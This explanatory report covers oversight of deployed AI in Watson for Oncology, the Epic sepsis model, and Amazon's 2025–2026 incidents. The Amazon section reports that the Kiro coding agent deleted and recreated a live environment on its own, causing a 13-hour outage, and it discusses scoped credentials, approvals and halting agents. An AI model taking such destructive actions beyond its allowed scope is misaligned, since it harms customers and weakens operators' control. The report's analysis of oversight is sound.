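Most published studies of the system compared its advice with that of a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to decide how to treat individual patients. The results varied widely. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* compared the two for 250 patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, China, and found agreement in 91% of cases. Agreement was 72% for stage II rectal cancer and 100% for second-line treatment, which doctors give after a first treatment has failed. The second-line result is surprising because the evidence for such treatment is often thin and doctors tend to disagree about it more.

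In an unpublished study, oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen agreed with the system in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that included the oncology department, said they had told IBM that the system relied too much on American studies and too little on large studies from Europe and elsewhere.

A 2026 systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found 26 studies of the system from China, South Korea, Thailand, India and the United States. Agreement with its advice ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. It was generally lower for patients who were older or had advanced disease, and in places where the recommended therapies were hard to obtain. In those places, a doctor might reject advice they considered medically sound.

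Part of the variation may also come from what researchers count as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies covering 2,463 patients. It reported an agreement rate that included cases where the board chose either a treatment the system recommended or one it listed as an alternative. Under this definition, a match is more likely when the system lists several acceptable treatments.

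Even a strict measure of agreement would not show whether the advice was correct. Suppose a hospital compares the system with its tumour board for 100 patients and they agree on 90. If both chose an outdated drug for five of those 90, all five would still count as successes. In the other ten cases, the board might be right because it knows which drugs the pharmacy can supply, or the system might be right because the board has missed a recent trial, but the score would be 90% either way. To learn more, the hospital would have to examine each disagreement or follow patients to see how they fared.

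IBM knew about this weakness. One of the 2017 presentations stated that the company's agreement studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. According to Scientific American, all but one of the studies up to September 2017 were conducted by paying customers, had IBM staff among their authors, or both.

### Warnings inside IBM

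Andrew Norden, an oncologist and IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, gave the two presentations that STAT obtained. They circulated widely among the division's managers. Norden reported that IBM's medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, the system recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

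Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this recommendation came from system testing and did not concern a real patient. The documents do not mention harm to any patient, but they were product reviews that did not include patient follow-up, so they do not show that nobody was harmed.

IBM replied that it had improved the system continuously, with 11 software releases in the past year that included national guidelines for several cancers. According to HealthExec, IBM also said that STAT's account was out of date. This may be partly true, because the documents were a year old. However, Norden had identified a problem with the source of the recommendations that more releases would not necessarily fix. He proposed either adding more cases, with statisticians setting the minimum number, or basing the system on standard guidelines adapted to each location, with Memorial Sloan Kettering's own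 approaches marked as such. The second proposal would have shown a doctor in Bangkok which advice was the New York hospital's preference. STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted either proposal.

Norden also explained why IBM might not want better evidence. He warned that a rigorous study of a product already on sale could be "embarrassing at best" and seriously damage the business. He left IBM in August 2017.

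### What a receiving hospital could change

Doctors could override any recommendation, and Memorial Sloan Kettering said that treatment decisions required the treating physician's judgement. But how easily they could do so depended on the hospital. At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat in a room with five doctors while a television displayed the system's advice and survival figures. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, said it would be humiliating for a senior doctor to keep pushing for a different treatment against that evidence. He considered this an improvement because junior doctors could now challenge their elders, but the same pressure would apply to a senior doctor who was right.

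Questioning the system was harder. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in Busan, said that it sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used the drug only when it had. The system supported its advice with a study of patients whose cancer had spread, and could not explain why it recommended the drug for a patient whose cancer had not. Its recommendations came from its training, and it searched the literature separately for studies to show beside them. Kang could see that the study did not fit his patient, but he could not examine the actual reason for the recommendation, which was a decision made in New York.

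Hospitals had some power to correct the advice they received. IBM said that customers could adapt the system to local practice, drug availability and cost, and that it had recently introduced tools to make this cheaper and quicker. Bumrungrad added information about its own treatments. Nan Chen, who managed the programme there, said its oncologists were unimpressed because they did not need a machine to repeat what they had just taught it. There is no sign that this gave Bumrungrad any control over the judgements that Memorial Sloan Kettering supplied to all the other hospitals. A hospital that wanted to change the underlying training had to persuade IBM and the New York specialists.

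Those specialists could not make changes quickly either. Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, recalled that one conference presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. To update the system, his team had to add both literature and cases, which he admitted was "a struggle". Until the update, a receiving hospital that knew about the new guidelines could only override the old advice for each patient or stop asking for it.

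Hospitals with their own oncologists could fairly easily restrict or stop their use of the system. At Jupiter, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details before requesting advice, so the hospital could limit the system's use by choosing which patients to enter. One doctor there told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases." Rigshospitalet could stop using it because its oncologists would go on treating patients as before.

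UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed the system's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Chen, whose company was the hospital's majority owner, said that the version Bumrungrad had modified was extremely useful there. The advice had moved from New York to Bangkok and then to Ulaanbaatar. It may well have been better than what generalists with little cancer training could offer. But the doctors would have had difficulty noticing when it did not suit their patients, so their high rate of agreement with the system was not good evidence that its advice was right. If they switched it off, they had no specialist to ask.

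### MD Anderson's separate project

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, was building a different system with IBM's Watson technology. The hospital wanted its Oncology Expert Advisor to help doctors elsewhere provide the same standard of care as its own specialists. IBM told STAT that this work was separate from Watson for Oncology. The project ended without being used to treat anyone, and the public account of its failure mostly concerns contracts, although it is often cited as evidence that Watson gave bad medical advice.

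The first contract, signed in June 2012, covered patients with a lower-risk form of myelodysplastic syndrome, a disease of the bone marrow. The trade magazine CIO reports that the project added five more types of leukaemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later. MD Anderson and IBM extended the contract 12 times. The hospital spent $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). Almost $40 million went to IBM and more than $21 million to the consultancy PwC.

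In 2016 the hospital replaced its medical records software, and nobody updated the adviser to work with the new software. IBM ended its support on 1 September 2016, just over four years after the first contract. The agreement then in force prohibited anyone from using the system to treat patients, except as needed for testing. The hospital complied and never put the system into clinical use.

Accounts differ on who decided to end the project. The university's auditors recorded that IBM had withdrawn support. Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reports that Ronald DePinho, the hospital's president, told staff the project was "placed on hold" while it developed a better commercial plan. In Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, IBM called the pilot a success that could probably have continued "had MD Anderson chosen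 to do so".

The hospital could have stopped the project at any of its 12 extensions. Large contracts needed approval from the university's board, but almost all of the spending went ahead without it, and Engadget (2017) reports that payments to IBM were just small enough to avoid the requirement. The university's rules for IT projects were another check. Lynda Chin, who led the project until she left MD Anderson in April 2015, regarded it as research and did not think the rules applied, but the auditors disagreed. Chin said that the hospital's senior IT managers attended weekly meetings and should have raised any concerns there. But managers have less power to stop a project by objecting in a meeting than by withholding an approval it needs. Objecting may also have been harder because Chin was married to DePinho, the hospital's president.

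Even someone with the authority to stop the project would have struggled to judge its progress. The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence* reports that the auditors checked ten invoices and found evidence of proper review and approval for only two. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, wrote that goals had changed as the research developed, and that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the new goals. Chin rejected the criticism, saying her team had reviewed the work and received what it paid for, although not exactly as the original contracts described.

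The auditors did not assess whether the system gave good advice. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes IBM as replying that the audit had credited Watson with "90% accuracy" on lung cancer. According to Becker's Hospital Review, that figure came from interviews with staff and was the rate at which the system agreed with experts.

The auditors did their work in the autumn of 2016, after IBM had withdrawn. When the university published their report on 31 January 2017, it was looking for new partners to help MD Anderson apply the same kind of technology to cancer treatment and had not ruled out IBM.

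## A sepsis model at the University of Michigan: switching off a system that has gone out of date

Unlike MD Anderson's adviser, which never reached a patient, the Epic Sepsis Model was in daily use across the United States in April 2020. That month, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19. Nurses had reported getting too many alerts, and a hospital committee had the authority to turn the alerts off.

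Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment can save lives, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop it.

### What the model predicted

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released the model as part of that software in 2018. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as a penalised logistic regression. Such a model weights each item in a patient's record, adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a probability. Developers calculate the weights from past patients' records, and the penalty keeps the weights small so that the model does not learn chance patterns in the data. A nurse who doubted an alert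 therefore had no written rule to check, unlike Digital's engineers, who could check XCON's rules.

The model also depended on how hospitals had recorded sepsis in the past. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, the labels hospitals attach to a patient's stay to get paid. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher there called that definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a high score could partly reflect what the doctor already suspected.

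The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician and researcher, explains in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan set its inpatient alerts to go off at a score of 6. Even if the scores had been exactly right, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would not have developed sepsis in that time. Hospitals accept many false alarms because a missed case can be fatal, but staff who see too many may stop paying attention, a problem known as alert fatigue.

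### How COVID-19 made the model out of date

During the first wave of the pandemic, Michigan's nurses reported that alerts had risen to levels that felt "untenable". The hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, which Singh headed, had the authority to decide what to do. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-wrote, reports that the committee took the model out of use because changes in the patients were producing spurious alerts.

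"The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence" gives the case as an example of dataset shift, where past data become a poor guide to present cases. COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The real model used more than fever, but suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital used to have 100 patients with a fever, 20 of whom had bacterial sepsis. A model trained on these patients would learn that a fever means a one-in-five chance of sepsis. If 300 more patients then arrived with a fever caused by a virus, and the number with bacterial sepsis stayed at 20, the true chance would be one in 20, but the model would still give one in five. An IT department checking for faults would find none, because the model's weights would be unchanged and the software would be working normally.

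The nurses could question the model and the committee could stop it, but neither could correct it. Epic owned the model, and hospitals could not retrain it on their own patients until Epic released a second version in 2022. As with the fine-tuned models described earlier, the quickest remedy for the people who noticed the problem was to switch the model off.

The nurses' reports mattered because someone acted on them. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make it easy for clinicians to report concerns, and that the committee acknowledge each concern and tell the clinician what it has done about it. Without a reply, a nurse has little reason to report the next problem.

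### Changes that nurses cannot see

Finlayson and colleagues warn that many causes of dataset shift are harder to notice than a pandemic. They group these causes into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* collects examples from earlier research.

In one example, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital switched to data management software that recorded identical measurements slightly differently. In another, American health officials introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis, and recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. A model whose developer defined sepsis by billing codes can therefore go out of date when payment changes, even if the patients stay the same.

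The IT department knows when it is replacing software, the billing office knows when codes are about to change, and a nurse may be the first to notice unfamiliar kinds of patients on the ward. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want the committee to collect warnings from all of them. They also suggest running a model silently before using it in a new setting, so that the hospital can compare its scores with what happens to patients before anyone acts on those scores.

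### Alert volumes at 24 hospitals

Alerts also increased at other hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) applied Michigan's threshold of 6 to scores from four health systems, counting at most one alert per patient per day. It aligned the figures by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
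|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

On a ward of 30 patients, alerts would rise from about three a day to about six within three weeks of the first case, while the staff were also learning to treat a new disease.

The figures do not prove that the model had become less accurate. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of those missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share of patients with an alert would have risen from 9% to about 14% with no extra alerts. The number of alerts also rose by 43%, but the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they treat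 dataset shift as only a possible cause. Their paper is more cautious than the letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, although Singh was an author of both.

Michigan could pause the model without settling this question first. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their responses around bacterial sepsis, so the usual steps might not suit a patient with COVID-19. The nurses' evidence was good enough to justify a pause, though it would not have been enough to decide whether to keep the model permanently.

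### What replaced the alerts

Neither the letter nor the 24-hospital study describes a fallback procedure at Michigan. The alerts had supplemented the work of nurses and doctors, who kept examining patients and ordering tests after the alerts were switched off. This made the decision to switch them off easier than it would be for a hospital like UB Songdo in Mongolia, where no cancer specialist could take over from Watson.

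Hospitals have an older way to warn of sepsis, using simple clinical rules. One common set, the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome, uses temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. But a COVID-19 patient with a fever and rapid breathing could also meet those criteria, so a hospital that fell back on them in April 2020 might have replaced one source of false alarms with another. A fallback procedure needs checking against the same change that caused the original problem.

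Michigan's shutdown was also temporary. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study reports that all its sites, including Michigan, were using the original model for alerts before they moved to version 2, which Michigan did in late 2024. The researchers would have liked to run both versions silently, without showing alerts, for a fair comparison, but could not because the sites depended on the models for clinical care. This included Michigan, although it had managed without the alerts in the spring of 2020.

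### How well the model worked before the pandemic

In June 2021, more than a year after the shutdown, Michigan's researchers published a test of the model on the hospital's own patients. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) studied 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7% involved sepsis. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) dates the stays to between December 2018 and October 2019, so COVID-19 did not affect the results.

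The paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reported an area under the curve of 0.63. This measures discrimination, the chance that the model scored a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported a much better figure. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a later review, gives the two other results that mattered most on the wards. The model's sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so only 12 of every 100 patients it flagged had the condition. Together, these figures imply that it flagged about 7,000 stays, or nearly one in five.

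Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The Michigan researcher who criticised the billing codes accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and attributed the different figures to how each side defined sepsis and when it began. A hospital deciding whether to use the alerts needs the definition that matches the patients it wants to treat.

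A positive predictive value of 12% means that staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Assuming each check takes ten minutes, finding one case takes about 80 minutes. The hospital would have averaged about 22 flagged patients a day over the study period and spent nearly four hours a day checking them. Fewer than three of the 22 would have had sepsis, and the model would have missed about five other patients with sepsis each day. Clinicians probably already suspected sepsis in some of the cases it did find. In the 2026 study, the original model did much worse when researchers compared it with the moment clinicians first ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis.

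The nurses' reports in 2020 could not have revealed the worst of these faults, which was that the model missed two sepsis cases in three. Nurses can see that there are too many alerts, but a missed patient produces no alert. To find the missed cases, somebody had to compare the scores in every patient's records with the eventual diagnosis. A hospital that relies only on complaints will learn about excessive alerts long before it learns about missed cases.

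### Version 2 and the need for local checks

The second version of Epic's sepsis model combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it in 2026 on 227,091 hospital visits at Michigan and three other health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 (at Michigan) to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version on the same patients.

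The hospitals also needed very different thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alerts at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set them at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. The vendor cannot choose a good threshold for every hospital, so someone at each hospital has to work out its threshold, and do so again when its mix of patients changes.

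Staff still had to check alerts when the scores were more accurate. The table shows how many alerts Michigan's staff would handle for each true case at that threshold, depending on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. The times again assume ten minutes per alert.

| Sepsis follows | Alerts per true case | Staff time per true case |
|---|---|---|
| At any point in the stay | 8 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
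| Within 12 hours | 35 | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Within 4 hours | 69 | 11 hours 30 minutes |

The longer times overstate the workload because they count repeated high scores for the same patient, and a nurse who has just examined a patient does not start again 15 minutes later. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts for several hours, though this does not improve accuracy. Measured over the whole stay, version 2 needs about as many checks per case as the original did in 2021, but it finds 60% of cases, compared with 33% for the original. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined and selected cases differently.

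In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in 31,951 hospital stays. The area under the curve for version 2 was 0.86 when they judged it by each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. A hospital committee that sees only the first figure may expect a much better tool than the one its nurses use, because nurses have to respond to scores as they arrive and cannot know which will be the highest.

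The 2026 study's good results may slightly overstate the model's performance, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the study used those same orders to decide who had a suspected infection. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version came in, which makes a large bias less likely. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally, silence repeat alerts and plan how staff will deal with false ones. Epic told them that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 were still using the original.

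Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a California law, SB 503, that will make some local monitoring a legal duty from 1 January 2027. It covers AI systems that help clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Developers will have to give hospitals a statement of each system's intended uses and foreseeable risks, with recommendations for monitoring it. Hospitals will have to monitor the system's effects and deal with problems they find or could reasonably foresee. The law is mainly about bias against groups of patients, so a model that performs equally badly for all patients may receive less attention. Dealing with a problem could mean anything from changing a threshold to shutting the system down, and a hospital still needs a committee that can choose between them.

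### Whether a nurse can safely disagree

A committee can take weeks to act, as Michigan's did in an emergency. Until it does, a nurse has to decide whether to set aside a sepsis alert, or whether to call a doctor about a patient whose score is low. Some nurses say they cannot do either. Healthcare Brew reports a survey in which 48% of respondents said automated reports often did not match their own assessments, and 29% said they could not override the AI with their clinical judgement.

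Some unions have negotiated contract terms on hospitals' use of AI. National Nurses United, an American union, says that a 2024 agreement at Mission Hospital in North Carolina prevents the hospital from using AI without the union's approval. This gives nurses a say before a system is introduced, which is different from a right to disagree with one already in use. In New York, the state nurses' association NYSNA announced agreements with Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals in February 2026 that included its members' first contractual safeguards against AI there. Fortune (2026) reported that about 10,500 nurses ratified the contracts on 11 February, after a strike that began on 12 January.

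California's legislature passed two bills on the subject in 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed one of them, AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires hospitals, clinics and doctors to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement whenever AI output informs a patient's care. They also may not let AI carry out on its own any clinical work that the law reserves for licensed staff. The state's medical and other professional boards can enforce AB 1979. According to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026), hospital groups, health plans and technology companies objected that the bill's definition of AI was too broad and could cover tools already regulated and in wide use.

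The bill that Newsom vetoed, AB 2575, addressed punishment directly. The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker who was using professional judgement in direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on, the output" of such a system, and would have let workers complain of retaliation to the state's Labor Commissioner. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a nurse's failure to override the system broke the link between the system and the harm. Without that provision, a hospital could discourage nurses from overriding a tool and then blame them for following it.

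The June version also gave staff the right to a list of the AI systems in use and to details of each one's training, testing and limits. By late August, the bill's title no longer mentioned the part of the law that would have contained those duties (LegiScan, *CA AB2575*, 2026).

Hospitals, doctors' groups and health plans jointly opposed the bill. Their letter, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override a system and let them disregard potentially life-saving information. It also claimed that a hospital would risk liability for using peer review or discipline to address a clinician's mistake. The June text did not go that far. It kept each worker's duty to meet the normal standard of care, so a hospital could apparently still have disciplined a nurse for a negligent decision.

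The objection does raise a real difficulty, though. Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert, the patient gets worse and the hospital disciplines her. The hospital may say it is punishing a careless examination, and she may say it is punishing the override, but both describe the same act. The word "solely" also weakens her case, since an employer can usually find a second reason, such as late paperwork. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom called this standard of proof impractical in his veto message and added that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical care.

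California nurses may still have other employment protections, including another new law, SB 947, which applies to employers in general from July 2027. It bars them from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone, and requires a person to corroborate the decision with other evidence. A hospital that used software to score how often nurses followed alerts therefore could not punish a nurse for a low score alone. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the bills Newsom had signed but told Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, that more work remained on AI in healthcare and human oversight.

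A federal bill would go further than California's. Senator Edward Markey introduced the Right to Override Act in October 2025, and LegisTrack's *Right to Override Act* (2025) lists it as in committee. It would protect health professionals from punishment for overriding AI and require employers to adopt policies that allow timely overrides. MeriTalk reports that employers would also have to train staff to override AI systems, provide a way to report wrong or biased outputs, and keep anyone who overrides a system anonymous. A committee like Michigan's could then learn that the nurses on one ward were rejecting most of their sepsis alerts, without telling managers which nurses had done so.

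## Amazon in 2025 and 2026: outdated internal documents, AI agents and approval rules

At Amazon, the American retailer and cloud computing company, an engineer can change a live system on an AI tool's advice, or the tool can make the change itself. Press reports and Amazon's own statements describe one case of each between December 2025 and March 2026. Some coverage merged the two into a single story that AI-written code broke Amazon's systems, which the company denies.

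### The interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending, stopped working in mainland China for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to the technology news site GeekWire, these people said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes by itself. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources on which the service ran.

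Amazon replied on 20 February that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The fault lay in a role, a set of permissions attached to a person or program. Amazon said that no customers had asked about the interruption, and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have run into the same problem. In the reply, Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment.

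Amazon has a point about the permissions, since a person with the same role could also have deleted the environment. But an engineer who types a delete command knows that she is deleting something, while one who asks an agent to fix a fault may learn only afterwards how it did so. Futurism reports that, according to Amazon employees, colleagues had treated the AI tools as an extension of the operator and given them the operator's permissions. The employees also said that, unusually, the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. If all of this is accurate, only the engineer who started the job could have refused authorisation.

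### The retail outages of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 users reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" (a release of new or changed software). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times count of four serious incidents on the site that week.

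Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, devoted part of a weekly meeting on 10 March to the outages. A briefing for the meeting, which the Financial Times obtained, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one mistake had affected many systems or customers. Techzine reports that the briefing listed new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and that a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" was removed before the meeting.

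In its reply, published on 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (a set of web pages that employees can edit). The reply does not identify the incident, so there is no good reason to assume that an old wiki page caused the six-hour outage, as some headlines implied.

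The briefing and the reply may both be accurate. Amazon counted incidents in one week, while the briefing described a pattern that had begun in the third quarter of 2025. Also, a change that an engineer makes by hand on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. Outsiders cannot tell how much AI contributed over the whole period without seeing the incident reports.

| Press claim | Amazon's response |
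|---|---|
| Kiro caused the December interruption | A misconfigured role caused it |
| AI tools caused a second AWS outage | False; a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon |
| AI-written code caused several retail outages | False; one incident involved AI advice and none involved AI-written code |
| Junior and mid-level engineers now need senior approval for AI-assisted changes | False |
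| Job cuts led to more incidents | Disputed |

Amazon also argued that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let an engineer's error spread further than it should have. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, thought this was a poor defence. The outdated page helps explain why the engineer made the mistake, and the missing safeguard explains why it did so much damage.

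### How an old page leads to a wrong change

The following example is invented, because Amazon has not published the page or the advice. According to a 2023 wiki page, engineers can change a timeout setting in the pricing service at any time because it affects only a test server. In 2025 the pricing team connects the setting to live servers in every region, but nobody updates the page.

1. An engineer asks the AI tool how to stop price requests from failing. The tool searches the wiki and retrieves the old page. The search does not compare the page with how the service works now.
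2. The language model combines the page with its general knowledge of timeouts and advises her that she can safely raise the setting. Nobody at the company ever wrote that advice. The model inferred it, to use Amazon's word.
3. The engineer reads a clear answer in the present tense. On the wiki itself, she might have noticed the date, or a colleague's comment that the page needed updating.
4. She changes the setting. The deployment software confirms that she has permission and that the new value is a valid number.
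5. The change reaches every region at once, and prices disappear from the website.

An agent with permission to change settings could do all of this without anyone reading the advice. In *CAGE-1*, a proposed framework for evaluating companies' AI agents, Sure (2026) considers a bad action based on outdated retrieved information riskier than a bad answer.

The error is easiest to prevent when the team changes the service. If the page has a named knowledge owner, the team can refuse to close the job until she has checked the page. This does not work for pages that everyone has forgotten, so pages also need a review date and an expiry date. Expiry should remove the page from the tool's index, because a date printed at the top had little effect in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. Automatic expiry also removes correct pages whose owners are late with their reviews, but the company could keep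 expired pages on the wiki for people to read.

The tool can also show its source next to the answer, with the owner's name and the date of the last review. If the engineer in the example had looked, she would have seen that nobody had checked the page for two years. If she suspected a mistake, she would need a button to report it. The report should include her question, the answer and the retrieved passage, and it should go to the page's owner rather than to the team that runs the AI tool. Pressing the button could also suspend the page from the index until the owner replies, so a mistaken report would make a correct page unavailable for a few hours.

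### Keeping documents current at Microsoft's help desk

Reviewing thousands of pages takes a lot of time. Microsoft's *AI for Knowledge Management*, by the company's internal IT department, describes how a team of five at its employee help desk used to review 1,900 self-service articles and 1,700 articles for support staff every six months. This was close to a full-time job, and it left out many of the company's internal document sites. Each person had to review 720 articles in six months, or about six per working day, and the team relied on subject experts to confirm whether articles were still accurate. The team still learned of some errors only after employees had followed an article to a dead end. An article that became wrong the day after its review could mislead people for almost six months.

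Microsoft's new system starts from support tickets, which record employees' problems and how support staff solved them. AI software extracts the real problem and the steps that fixed it, then groups similar tickets so that one-off cases do not clutter the articles. It compares each common fix with the existing articles and scores how well they match. If the score is below 40%, it proposes a new article. Between 40% and 80%, it proposes adding the missing details to an existing article, and above 80% it makes no changes. Subject experts receive the proposals by email and validate them.

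Suppose 60 employees cannot connect their new phones to the office network, and support staff solve the problem each time by installing a security certificate. If the article on phones covers everything except the certificate, it might score 65%. The expert would then receive a draft that adds the certificate step, perhaps within days of the first tickets and months before the next scheduled review.

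The upper threshold could let serious errors through. An article that is right except for one number, like the policy that changed from 30 days to 60, may well score above 80%, so the system will not flag it for review. Support staff may also follow an outdated article and record its steps as the fix, so the ticket will match the article. An employee who does not realise that an answer is wrong will not open a ticket. The help desk still needs scheduled reviews for articles where a small error would have serious consequences.

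None of the three score bands leads to an article's removal, either. In the talk *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*, AWS engineer Liguori (2026) recommends that teams remove obsolete material from the knowledge their agents use, as well as add what is missing.

Microsoft expects its system to save 16,000 hours a year and cut support tickets by 10%. Five people together work about 10,000 hours a year, so other staff would have to account for much of the time saved. The expected savings and ticket reduction are forecasts for a product that Microsoft was still testing and planned to release to customers.

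### Restricting and halting an agent

Better documents might not have helped in the December incident, since no account of it mentions an outdated page. To prevent a failure like that, a company has to limit what its agents can do.

An agent changes other systems by sending them requests. Each request includes a credential, which the receiving system checks to see which actions are permitted. If the agent uses an engineer's credential, it can do anything she can, and the logs may not show which of them acted. Sure argues that companies must not treat user access and agent access as interchangeable. An agent with its own narrow role might be able to read logs and restart a server, but the system would reject its request to delete an environment. That is safer than instructing the agent never to delete anything, because a model can fail to follow an instruction. However, someone has to configure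 the role correctly, which by Amazon's account did not happen in December.

When a job does require deletion, the company can hold the action until a second person approves it. In one of Sure's examples, an agent prepares a $75,000 payment, and the system holds the instruction until the payment meets the approval threshold. After the December interruption, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. But a reviewer who approves an hour's access may never see what the agent does with it. To stop a deletion, the reviewer needs to see the planned action and a list of everything it will remove.

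An administrator can stop a running agent by withdrawing its credentials, after which other systems reject its requests. However, some credentials remain valid until they expire, and the agent may have started other programs with their own credentials, so the administrator needs a list of all these credentials. If the agent's job is to delete an environment and recreate it, the safest time to stop it is before the deletion. If someone stops it between the two steps, the service stays down until people rebuild the environment themselves.

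Rollback means returning a system to its last working version. In the invented pricing example, the team could restore the old timeout quickly because it is a single value. A deleted environment is harder to restore because the team needs a backup or an exact description to rebuild it from. Rollback does not recover the sales a shop lost in the meantime.

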